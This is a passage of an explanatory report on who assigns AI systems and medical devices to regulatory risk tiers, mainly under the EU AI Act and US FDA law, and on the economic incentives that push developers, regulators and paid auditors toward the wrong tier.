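# Who decides an AI system's risk tier: the developer, the regulator or an accredited third party

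## Three decisions behind every risk tier

A risk tier is a category, set by law or by a company's own rules, that determines which duties apply to a product according to how much harm it could do. The United States has sorted medical devices into such tiers since 1976. The European Union built its 2024 AI Act around the same idea, and several developers of the most capable AI models have written tiers for their own models. Someone has to place each product in a tier, and a mistake gives the product the wrong duties from its first day on sale. The candidates are the developer (the "provider" in EU AI law, the "manufacturer" in device law), a public authority and an accredited outside body.

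The argument for having tiers is mostly about avoiding waste. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* lists the effects of giving a device more oversight than it needs: extra cost, later access for patients, and less staff time for devices that are risky or new. A 510(k), the notification that manufacturers submit for many mid-tier devices, now averages over 1,000 pages, more than double the 2009 figure. Manual toothbrushes are also medical devices under US law, but requiring that much paperwork for each new one would not protect anyone, and the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* uses them as an example of a device with exemptions.

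EU lawmakers reasoned similarly. The European Commission's *Recital 26*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, calls for binding rules that are proportionate and effective, and stricter for more serious risks. Given that aim, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that lawmakers left systems at the Act's lowest risk level alone because the costs of regulating them would outweigh the benefits.

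### The EU levels and the US device classes

Officials usually describe the AI Act as having four risk levels, as does *Risk levels*, an outline by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The highest level covers prohibited systems, such as those that score people on their social behaviour. The second level, high-risk, includes AI that screens job applicants, assesses credit or helps police judge who may offend, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Developers may sell high-risk systems only after meeting requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Systems at the third level have transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. The fourth level covers everything else, which is most AI, and carries no new obligations.

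Gasiola and colleagues count three levels of risk, because legal scholars have argued that the transparency duties do not form a separate level. The scholars have a point, since separate levels should not overlap, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that a chatbot inside a high-risk system carries both the transparency and the high-risk duties.

Only part of this is in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the original bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules will apply to the Act's listed uses from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. So there is no evidence yet on how well developers classify their own products under the full rules.

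General-purpose AI models, the large models on which other firms build products, fall outside the four levels and have their own two tiers. All their developers must document the model and respect copyright law, though some requirements are lighter for open-source releases. Developers of models in the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, such as the model's use in making biological weapons or carrying out major cyberattacks.

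US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices carry general controls, which include registering with the FDA and reporting injuries. Class II adds special controls, often specific to one kind of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III, for devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, requires premarket approval, which means the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently rather than by comparison with an older device. In the training presentation *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, FDA officer Piermatteo puts 35% of devices in class I, 53% in class II and 9% in class III, and lists 3% as unclassified.

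The EU AI Act and US medical device law treat unfamiliar products in opposite ways. An AI system that matches nothing on the Act's lists falls into the lowest tier, which carries almost no obligations. A US device of a type that nobody sold before 1976 automatically starts in class III by law, as the FDA explains, however harmless it is. The manufacturer of a novel, low-risk device therefore has a strong reason to ask the regulator for a lower class, while an EU developer with a novel AI system has no comparable reason to consult anyone.

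### Defining, placing and checking

EU lawmakers made the defining decision for programs that read CVs and rank applicants when they put AI for filtering job applications on a list of high-risk uses annexed to the Act. That decision covers every such product. The developer then decides whether its particular program is a product of that kind, which is called self-classification. The last decision is whether the program meets the high-risk requirements. EU law calls this check a conformity assessment. The developer carries it out itself for some products, which is known as internal control, while others are checked by a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has authorised for the purpose.

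This report is about the decision to place a product in a tier, which is easy to overlook beside the other two. The developer normally makes it, though people who hear that risky AI products "need third-party assessment" may well assume that the third party does. The outside body gets involved only after the developer has concluded that the product is high-risk, and it has no occasion to examine a product whose developer concluded the opposite. Under-classification, meaning placement in a lower tier than the rules would give if correctly applied, therefore removes the check that might have exposed it.

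EU law ties the decisions together in one place, by making the risk tier depend partly on who must check the product under another law. AI inside a regulated product such as a medical device counts as high-risk only if, among other things, the older law on that product already requires a third-party assessment.

The table shows who makes each decision in four regimes. The last row covers frontier companies' safety frameworks, which are documents that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models.

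| Regime | Who defines the tiers | Who places a product or model | Who checks the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, products | EU lawmakers; the Commission can update the high-risk list | The developer | The developer or, for some products, a notified body |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU lawmakers; the Commission can update the thresholds | The developer reports; the Commission can overrule it | The developer, under Commission supervision |
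| US medical devices | Congress | The FDA, by type of device | The FDA before sale, unless the device is exempt |
| Frontier companies' frameworks | The company | The company | The company, sometimes with outside testers |

The FDA's cell in the placing column is slightly simplified. Congress created the classes, and the FDA has since assigned about 1,700 generic types of device to them. But a manufacturer normally starts by working out which type its own device belongs to, using a public database, with search instructions in the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. The match can change the class. Piermatteo gives the example of stethoscopes, which are class I if manual and class II if electronic, although both fall under the same regulation. So even a regulator-assigned tier depends to some degree on how the developer describes its product.

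A vague definition also makes it harder to separate defining a tier from placing a system in it. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating it in either the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. They point out that the result depends on what counts as an event. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming somebody in any single conversation and holds a million conversations a year. The risk looks negligible per conversation, but if the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm over the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

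One of the Act's bans covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way that is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, so a developer has to estimate that likelihood to apply the ban. The Act also lets a developer conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk as used. In such cases, whoever assigns a product to a tier also decides part of how the tier is defined.

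### Purpose for products, capability for models

Most product tiers depend on intended purpose, the use that a developer states for its product. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the developer's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. US device law works similarly but uses the term "intended use". In the FDA's example, a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" gives it a narrower use, which can affect its class.

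A tier of this kind depends on how a system is used, whatever the technology, so one program could be illegal and another lawful even if they share nearly all their code. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions from their faces in EU workplaces, but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. Software that watches a pilot's face for signs of tiredness is therefore lawful. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives this example.

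The approach is poorly suited to products with no particular purpose. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some developers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to limit their exposure to the Act. Such a clause changes a chatbot's stated purpose but not its ability to rank job applicants.

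EU lawmakers instead tiered the models underneath such systems by capability. A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard moves as other developers release new models. It is also hard to measure, so under the Act's rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at roughly 17 trillion tokens. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold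 does not belong in the upper tier, and the Commission can designate an individual model below the threshold as upper-tier even if its developer disagrees.

A single rule can depend on both a system's intended purpose and its capabilities. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on selling them applies if that is the system's intended purpose, or if its design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not installed adequate safeguards. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban just by leaving the forbidden use out of the system's stated purpose. Lawmakers evidently did not trust stated purpose alone here, though they kept it as the main test for the high-risk level.

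### Who has the information

Both approaches rely on the developer, for different reasons. When the tier depends on purpose, the developer writes the evidence. The 2026 amendments made this even clearer when they narrowed the definition of "safety component", on which the tier of much AI inside machines and devices depends. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the explanatory text adds that the provider determines that purpose. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component, whatever its developer intended. Even then, the engineers who built a component are usually best able to predict how it fails.

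The developer can assess a model's capability directly because it has the model. It knows the parameter count and the size of the training data, so it can calculate the training compute before training ends, and it can test the model months before anyone outside sees it. The Commission mostly relies on the developer for this information. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, and must provide supporting information.

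An outsider can check a stated purpose far more easily than a capability. Anyone can read a sales page and compare it with what customers do with the product, and a rival firm may have a reason to. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes specialist staff and access that the developer controls, sometimes including a version of the model without its safeguards. A regulator would need that staff and access before it could assign models to risk tiers itself, but it could do much of the work of classifying hiring software using public web pages.

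The European Commission accepts, however, that some risks to fundamental rights become fully visible only in the context of use, which the employer or bank running a system knows better than the firm that sold it. Similarly, its *Recital 111* says that people may better understand the full range of a model's capabilities once it is on the market, by which time its developer has already had to decide whether to notify.

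## Why each decision-maker may choose the wrong tier

A developer may put its product in too low a tier because it misread the rules, or because the lower tier is cheaper. Giving the choice to a regulator or an auditor removes the developer's temptation but introduces others. The table lists the main pressures on each. Most of the theory behind the table comes from economists writing about crime, pollution, drug approval and credit ratings, so some of it fits tier choice better than the rest.

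| Who decides | Reasons to go too low | Reasons to go too high |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Saves compliance costs and delay; may not know that a rule applies | Fear of penalties; a defence if someone sues; a selling point; higher costs for rivals |
| Regulator | Workload and deadlines; influence from industry | Blame if a product in too low a tier does harm |
| Paid auditor | The client may take its next job elsewhere | A reputation for rigour; fees for the checks that a higher tier requires |

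### When under-classification pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In his account, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a developer whose product belongs in the higher tier, this gives a simple condition. Under-classification pays when

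S > q(F + R)

Here S is what the lower tier saves in compliance costs and delay, q is the chance that an authority catches the error, and F is the expected fine. R is the cost of moving up later, which might include taking the product off sale and rushing the paperwork. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) uses nearly the same condition, in which a person commits a harmful act if the benefit is at least the probability of an examination times the penalty.

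Suppose, for example, that the lower tier saves €1 million and F + R comes to €10 million. Under-classification then stops being profitable once q reaches 10%. If the authority doesn't fine good-faith mistakes and the developer can pass its choice off as one, only R is left. If R is €2 million, q must reach 50%. If R is below €1 million, no amount of inspection will deter the developer, because even certain discovery costs less than the lower tier saves.

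Vague rules make this worse. If an authority looking at the product would agree only half the time that the tier was wrong, the expected penalty halves, so the required q doubles, to 20% with fines and 100% without them. Kaplow and Shavell derive a more general version for examiners who miss real violations with probability m and find violations that never happened with probability w. People then break the law if the benefit is at least the expected penalty multiplied by 1 − m − w. Wrongful findings matter in their model because they make obeying the law less attractive. A developer with a high-risk product can avoid them by declaring the higher tier, so only m counts for that developer, and the condition becomes S > q(1 − m)(F + R). The developer can also raise m by drafting the product's intended purpose so that the lower tier looks right.

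Small firms are harder to deter. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty at a level they interpret as the offender's wealth. A start-up with €3 million in assets can't lose €10 million, whatever the statute allows, so q would have to reach 33% rather than 10%.

Governments may try to make up for rare inspections with very large fines. In Becker's model this works if offenders are neutral about risk, because cutting the chance of conviction and raising the punishment in proportion leaves behaviour unchanged and saves money on enforcement. But he adds that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. The same problem seems likely with tiers, since an official may hesitate to ruin a company over a debatable reading of a list. Becker also cites studies of seven types of serious crime in the United States, which found that the probability of conviction usually had more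 effect than the severity of the punishment, though companies may respond differently.

Tier choice otherwise fits Becker's theory fairly well. The theory doesn't require perfect knowledge or instant calculation, and a company with a legal department is probably closer to his rational offender than most people are. But until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, developers can only guess at q, which is how often authorities will catch a wrong tier.

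### Self-reporting and where to inspect

Self-classification is a kind of self-reporting, which Kaplow and Shavell added to Becker's theory. In their basic model, a person who reports a harmful act pays a fixed amount, while one who stays silent risks an examination and a larger penalty. People report if the fixed amount is no more than the expected penalty for silence. If the authority sets the two equal, people behave as they would without self-reporting, but the authority no longer has to examine those who report.

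They also model a choice among several harmful acts, which is closer to tiers. People report which act they committed and pay more for a worse one. In the best scheme, lying carries the maximum penalty and telling the truth carries no extra one. The authority examines people who report doing nothing harmful most often. It never examines people who report the worst acts, since nobody gains by falsely confessing to those. The examination rate for people who report category i is

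p_i = (r_max − r_i) / (s_max − r_i)

where r_i is the charge for that category, r_max is the highest charge and s_max is the most that anybody can be made to pay in total.

Compliance costs can stand in for the charges. Suppose the lowest tier costs nothing, a transparency tier costs €200,000 and the high-risk tier costs €1 million, with a maximum penalty of €10 million. The authority should then check the classification of 10% of products in the lowest tier, about 8% in the transparency tier and none in the high-risk tier. It would still have to inspect high-risk products for compliance, but it should look for wrong tiers mainly among products in the lowest tier. This is difficult under the AI Act, because a developer who decides that its system is outside the Act's lists has nothing to file, so the authority has to find the product first. Kaplow and Shavell give a reason for not requiring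 reports in such cases: processing them costs money, so collecting them may not be worthwhile for acts that do little harm.

In the best version of the scheme, everyone reports truthfully, but only if the authority can adjust the charge for each category and punish every lie as heavily as the law allows. Risk tiers meet these conditions only in part. The charge for a tier is the cost of complying with its duties. Lawmakers choose those duties to reduce harm, and the cost varies from firm to firm. An authority that excuses good-faith mistakes can't give every lie the maximum punishment, because it often can't tell a lie from a mistake.

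The theory also applies to developers who discover after launch that they chose the wrong tier. Suppose R is €2 million, F is €8 million and the authority waives the fine for anyone who comes forward. Owning up costs €2 million for certain. At a 10% chance of discovery, staying silent costs €1 million on average, so the developer says nothing. The chance of discovery would have to reach 20% before owning up was worthwhile, although 10% was enough to deter the same developer from choosing the wrong tier at the start. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts for admitting violations are often too small. Here even a complete waiver is too small, and the authority would have to cut R as well, perhaps by letting the product stay on sale while the developer meets the correct tier's requirements.

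### Honest mistakes and over-classification

Some developers don't know that they have anything to report. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, a company that sells a general office assistant could add a feature for sorting job applications without realising that the AI Act lists this use as high-risk. Larger fines do little to prevent such mistakes except give firms a reason to check, and clear guidance probably does more.

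Developers may not make honest mistakes in both directions equally often, but a tier that is too low is certainly more likely to go uncorrected than one that is too high. A developer that concludes its product is high-risk faces a large bill and has every reason to ask a lawyer for a second opinion, while one that concludes the opposite can start selling right away.

Developers also choose too high a tier on purpose, sometimes out of caution. In Kaplow and Shavell's model with errors, innocent people still face an expected penalty because an examiner may wrongly find against them. The same applies to a developer whose product is low-risk. If the chance of an examination is 10%, the chance that it ends in a wrongful finding is 10% and F + R is €10 million, the expected loss is €100,000. A risk-neutral developer would accept the higher tier out of fear only if it cost less than that, though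 a risk-averse one might pay somewhat more. So caution might well lead a company to put an unnecessary "you are talking to an AI" label on its product, but it is unlikely to make many companies take on €1 million of duties that they don't owe.

A developer usually needs another reason to choose a higher tier. Hospitals may trust a supplier's product more if it has met strict requirements, especially ones that a worse product would struggle to meet. A company that expects lawsuits may want to show a court that it followed the stricter rules, although the value of that defence depends on the court. Established firms with large compliance teams may want a higher tier because newcomers can't afford it, but this keeps rivals out only if the firms persuade lawmakers to move the whole product type up or persuade customers to insist on the higher tier. That motive therefore has more to do with how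 lawmakers define tiers than with how developers place products in them.

### Blame, workload and influence at the regulator

A regulator doesn't save S or pay F, but it can be blamed. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting's 2007 article on drug approval at the FDA, distinguishes between approving a bad product (a Type I error) and rejecting a good one (a Type II error). Putting a dangerous AI system in too low a tier is similar to approving a bad drug, and putting a harmless system in too high a tier is a milder version of rejecting a good drug.

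Wrongly approving a drug is a much easier error to see than wrongly rejecting or delaying one, because nobody can identify the patients whom the missing drug would have saved. Carpenter and Ting recall that Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested in a memorandum that its use in place of similar drugs had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. As an example of harm from delay, Carpenter and Ting cite an estimate that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. They warn that the estimate lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication. They didn't try to measure wrongful rejections in their own data, partly because it would be almost impossible to know which drugs every regulator had wrongly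 rejected.

Politicians react to the harms they can see. *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, an opinion piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which wants lighter regulation, quotes former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt. He said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA's failure to approve a new drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

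If officials expect nine times as much blame for a tier that is too low as for one that is too high, they will choose the upper tier for any product with more than a 10% chance of belonging there. With equal blame, the cut-off would be 50%. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator is similarly more cautious than the firm. The firm gains the full value of an approved product, while the regulator gains that value minus a fixed amount that represents its higher standard. Carpenter and Ting assume, but don't prove, that bad approvals hurt a regulator's reputation.

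In the paper's model, the regulator makes errors because the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run tests whose results everyone sees, and then decides whether to apply or give up. The regulator can only accept or reject. It discourages the worst products, but it often can't tell a product that is just good enough from one that falls just short, so it approves some bad products and rejects some good ones. If it had the firm's information and could run its own tests, it would make no errors. The paper's data on real approvals suggest that errors are fairly common. In a sample of 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, half later needed serious changes to their labels. Among 1,071 drugs from a later period, about 6% later left the market in at least one other highly developed country.

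The model fits best where a developer has to ask for a lower tier, as US manufacturers of novel, low-risk medical devices do. The FDA then considers only the devices whose makers thought a request worthwhile, and it relies heavily on what those makers tell it. The model fits less well in other respects. A developer can still sell a product in the higher tier if it meets the requirements. It also knows what the higher tier costs and can complain, so over-classification is easier to notice than a drug that never reaches the market, even if the customers who would have liked a cheaper product never hear of it. Carpenter and Ting also leave out extra testing and monitoring after approval, which regulators use to catch their own mistakes.

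Workload, however, gives the regulator a reason to choose a lower tier, since every product in an upper tier adds to what it must review. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the flaws in American drug review come from specific legislation rather than from greedy companies or inept officials. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards review, and in return the FDA decides within a set time, originally 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority ones. Carpenter and Ting cite an FDA estimate from that year that a company might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on sale, which gives some idea of how large the delay part of S can be.

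Deadlines may push tier decisions downwards by hurrying reviewers, but data on drug approvals are weak support for that claim. Carpenter and Ting found that shorter approval times went with fewer approvals of bad drugs on one of their two international measures, and the relationship on the other was too weak to be sure of. One explanation, from their model, is that regulators take a costly application as a sign of quality and become too trusting, while cheaper applications make them more sceptical. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that other changes in the same years, such as better ways to detect a drug's dangers, could also explain the result.

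Companies can also influence officials directly. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer to reward a lenient regulator with a well-paid job later rather than with a secret bribe, because other officials can see the job and learn that the firm rewards leniency. They find that restricting such moves based on what the official decided usually works better than banning them all. Their result is theoretical and doesn't show how often firms reward officials this way. It also applies more readily when an official decides the tier of one company's product. When the decision covers a whole type of device, every manufacturer of that type benefits, and each would rather let another company pay for the reward.

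### Auditors and their clients

An outside auditor doesn't sell the product and won't face a congressional hearing, but the developer usually pays it. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product passes some minimal standard. Sellers still pay, because buyers assume the worst about a product with no certificate. So a certificate can carry almost no information even when nobody has taken a bribe. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificates reveal almost nothing. That changes once producers can choose how good to make their products, because they need informative certificates to reward the effort.

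Lizzeri's result doesn't carry over easily to tiers. In his model, as Quesada and Peyrache describe it in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, the seller has no other way to signal quality, and the certifier can discover the true quality and commit to a rule about what it will disclose. An auditor that assigns tiers can't choose its own disclosure rule, because the law fixes the categories and the auditor has to name one. Software companies also have other ways to show quality, such as free trials.

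Unlike Lizzeri, Strausz (2004) explains why a client's future business would matter, in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. In his model, a certifier can be offered a bribe for a false top rating, but buyers discover a product's true quality after using it and never again trust a certifier who lied. The certifier stays honest if the future profit it would lose is at least as large as the biggest bribe on offer.

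Strausz's formula can be used to estimate how much a certifier must value future profit to refuse bribes. Suppose product values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fee is 0.25 and inspections cost nothing. Half of the producers buy an honest certificate, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per period. A bad producer would pay up to 0.75 for a false top rating. If the certifier values bribes the same as other income, it refuses only if profit in the next period is worth at least about 86% as much to it as the same profit today. If it expected to lose half of its future business to a rival, that threshold would rise to about 92%. Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees and works best when few certifiers share the market.

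In his model, the punishment comes from disappointed buyers, which doesn't suit risk tiers well. An employer who buys software to screen CVs won't discover by using it that it was in the wrong tier, and may not care. The harm falls on job applicants, who didn't choose the auditor and may never learn its name. Someone else has to take away the auditor's future business, most obviously the authority that accredited it.

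A certifier can become lenient without being bribed. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) describes a certifier that collects its fee in advance, whatever it decides, and still doesn't want to be too accurate. Accuracy attracts good sellers but drives away bad ones, who would probably be exposed. The certifier earns more when it has more clients, so it wants to be known as moderately accurate, and if it becomes known as very strict, it has a reason to lower its standards. Bouvard and Levy quote a former senior executive at the credit rating agency Moody's, who said that the firm had deliberately replaced a culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one.

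Theories disagree about how competition affects certifiers. In Strausz's model, it makes it harder for them to stay honest, while Lizzeri finds that it can lead them to reveal everything. In Bouvard and Levy's model, the effect depends on how many certificates a seller can hold. Competition improves standards if each seller can use only one certifier, because good sellers go to the more accurate one and bad sellers follow them. Standards fall if sellers can collect certificates from several. *Intermediaries Revisited* finds that mature markets tend to have a few certifiers, protected by switching costs. These certifiers invest in accuracy to keep their reputations but cut back from time to time to save money.

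When certification is voluntary, sellers of good products prefer an accurate certifier because its certificate impresses buyers. But if the law requires a certificate before a product can be sold, and accepts one from any accredited body, even a developer with an excellent product may prefer the quickest and cheapest auditor. Competition then rewards leniency, unless the authority that accredits the auditors checks their work.

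An auditor that decided tiers could also have a reason to set them too high, because a higher tier may require an outside assessment that the same auditor might hope to sell. Barring the auditor from selling that assessment would remove this reason, but the auditor would still have a reason to set tiers too low, because it would want the developer to come back with its next product.

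## How developers classify their own products under the EU AI Act

Developers use Article 6 of the EU AI Act to classify their own products before launch, and they don't need anyone's permission to put a product in a lower tier. Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk tier, one for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and one for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. The European Commission's *Article 6* contains the basic text, and lawmakers added three paragraphs to the article in July 2026.

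The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for regulated products), so there is no enforcement record yet. The most detailed guide to how they should work is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6. The public consultation ran until 23 June, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version yet. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

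### AI inside regulated products

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment under the older safety law. The European Commission notes in its draft that the AI Act builds on the risk classes in those older laws and doesn't change them. So if a manufacturer wrongly puts a medical device in a class that needs no third-party assessment under the older law, the AI in the device also stays out of the AI Act's high-risk tier.

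Most of the 2026 changes concern the term "safety component". In recital 7 of the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers explain that the old definition left developers unsure whether their systems qualified and could make too many of them high-risk. The amended definition has two tests, one based on the purpose the developer determines and the other on what happens if the AI fails. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of areas such as convenience, automation, performance or quality control.

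Under paragraph 1b, the failure test overrides that exclusion, so software with a harmless purpose can still be a safety component. The European Commission had already given the example in its draft of software that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. This software has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. Software that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill. In a table comparing the two tests, the Commission rates the developer's control as "high" when the answer depends on purpose and "lower" when it depends on failure.

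A manufacturer can still reach the lower tier under the failure test, but only by changing the appliance. If a separate mechanical valve cuts off the gas whenever combustion goes wrong, a software fault may no longer endanger anyone. That change makes the product safer, which rewriting the brochure alone would be unlikely to do.

The new wording is less clear about property. The definition includes failures that endanger property, while paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. So it isn't clear how a developer should classify a convenience feature that could flood an empty building.

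Paragraph 1c narrows the other condition by excluding outside assessments that the law requires solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. Lawmakers also moved machinery largely out of the AI Act. Article 6 still determines which AI in machines is high-risk, but the detailed requirements will come from machinery law.

### The list of uses and its exemption

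Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area are high-risk. For example, software that tracks an employer's reputation online is related to recruitment, but it doesn't select anybody, and the European Commission puts it outside the list.

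A developer whose product is on the list can still exempt it under Article 6(3), an option that doesn't exist for AI in regulated products. The system must meet one of four conditions, which all describe tasks that shouldn't materially influence a decision about a person. The examples in this table come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
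| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed piece of work | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking officials' completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal rules that bear on a benefits claim | Recommending a decision on the claim |

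In the European Commission's reading, a system that meets one condition for exemption counts as posing no significant risk, even if some risk remains, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how likely or severe a harm would be. Gasiola and colleagues criticised the lack of an official method for calculating risk, but this test doesn't require one. It also makes an exemption easier to check, because an outsider can observe what task a program performs more easily than estimate a probability.

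Exempting systems because their tasks are minor can overlook serious harm. The Commission suggests that a system could be exempt if it flags incomplete forms so that officials can return them to applicants. If the system makes a mistake when an applicant is close to a visa deadline, that procedural error might matter more than a poor ranking would. The Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly and always consider whether the system materially influences the outcome, but this brings back some of the judgement that the list of tasks was supposed to avoid.

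Developers can't avoid the high-risk tier by adding a human reviewer. High-risk systems already require human oversight, so promising it shouldn't remove the other duties. The Commission accepts human review only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. Dividing a product into modules that each look harmless doesn't avoid the tier either. If the modules' combined output materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission would treat them as a single system. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together.

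A listed system cannot use the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. The rule applies only to uses already on the list, so profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk, but the rule can still surprise developers. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to look for departures from its usual hiring patterns. The system could qualify for an exemption if it didn't also evaluate the recruiters' personal characteristics. Because it profiles the company's own staff, it is high-risk, even though the list is mainly meant to protect the applicants.

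An exemption frees both the developer and its customers from the high-risk duties, but the developer must still document its assessment before launch, under Article 6(4), and register the system in an EU database, under Article 49(2). The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which condition exempts it and why, and why it doesn't involve profiling. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody has to approve it.

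A developer avoids the high-risk duties whether it concludes that its product is outside the list or that it is exempt. Only if it claims the exemption does it have to file anything that alerts the authorities to the product, so in a doubtful case it has a reason to argue that the product is outside the list.

### How far the developer's description counts

Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends largely on its intended purpose, so a developer can influence the system's tier through what it writes about the product. A company may legitimately choose a market because the rules are lighter, for example by selling its software to librarians instead of recruiters. The problem is when a company changes only the description while selling to the same market.

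The European Commission proposes to read all of a developer's materials together, so a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't count if the advertising promotes those uses. If a developer presents a product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Bertuzzi reported that some developers of general-purpose systems already exclude high-risk uses in their usage policies. Under the draft, those exclusions would work only if the developers' demonstrations, customer stories and manuals are consistent with them.

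It is uncertain whether a court would go as far as the Commission on foreseeable uses. The Act defines intended purpose as the use "specified" in the developer's own information, and it has a separate category for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows this defined as use that doesn't accord with the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. A developer could argue that a use it never mentioned belongs in that category, however predictable it was. The Commission would presumably answer that a company advertising a tool for every purpose has mentioned them all. That is a fair reading of some advertisements, but a weaker one when the advertising is more specific.

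In the Commission's view, a system isn't high-risk just because it could be put to a high-risk use. Software for comparing tenders, for instance, could be used to choose between self-employed people, but that possibility alone doesn't make it high-risk, provided it evaluates the proposals and doesn't in practice select the people behind them.

A genuine exclusion of high-risk uses can also reduce a developer's legal duties. A customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the developer's duties, but the original developer must normally still help with documentation and technical access. The European Union's 2026 amendments release the original developer from this obligation if it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to include such a clause even when their own system's tier isn't in doubt.

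### One hiring tool, three descriptions

Suppose a company has written a program that extracts each applicant's education and experience from their CV, compares them with a job description and gives a match score from 0 to 100. The company could describe the program as a ranking tool, a CV database or a general document assistant.

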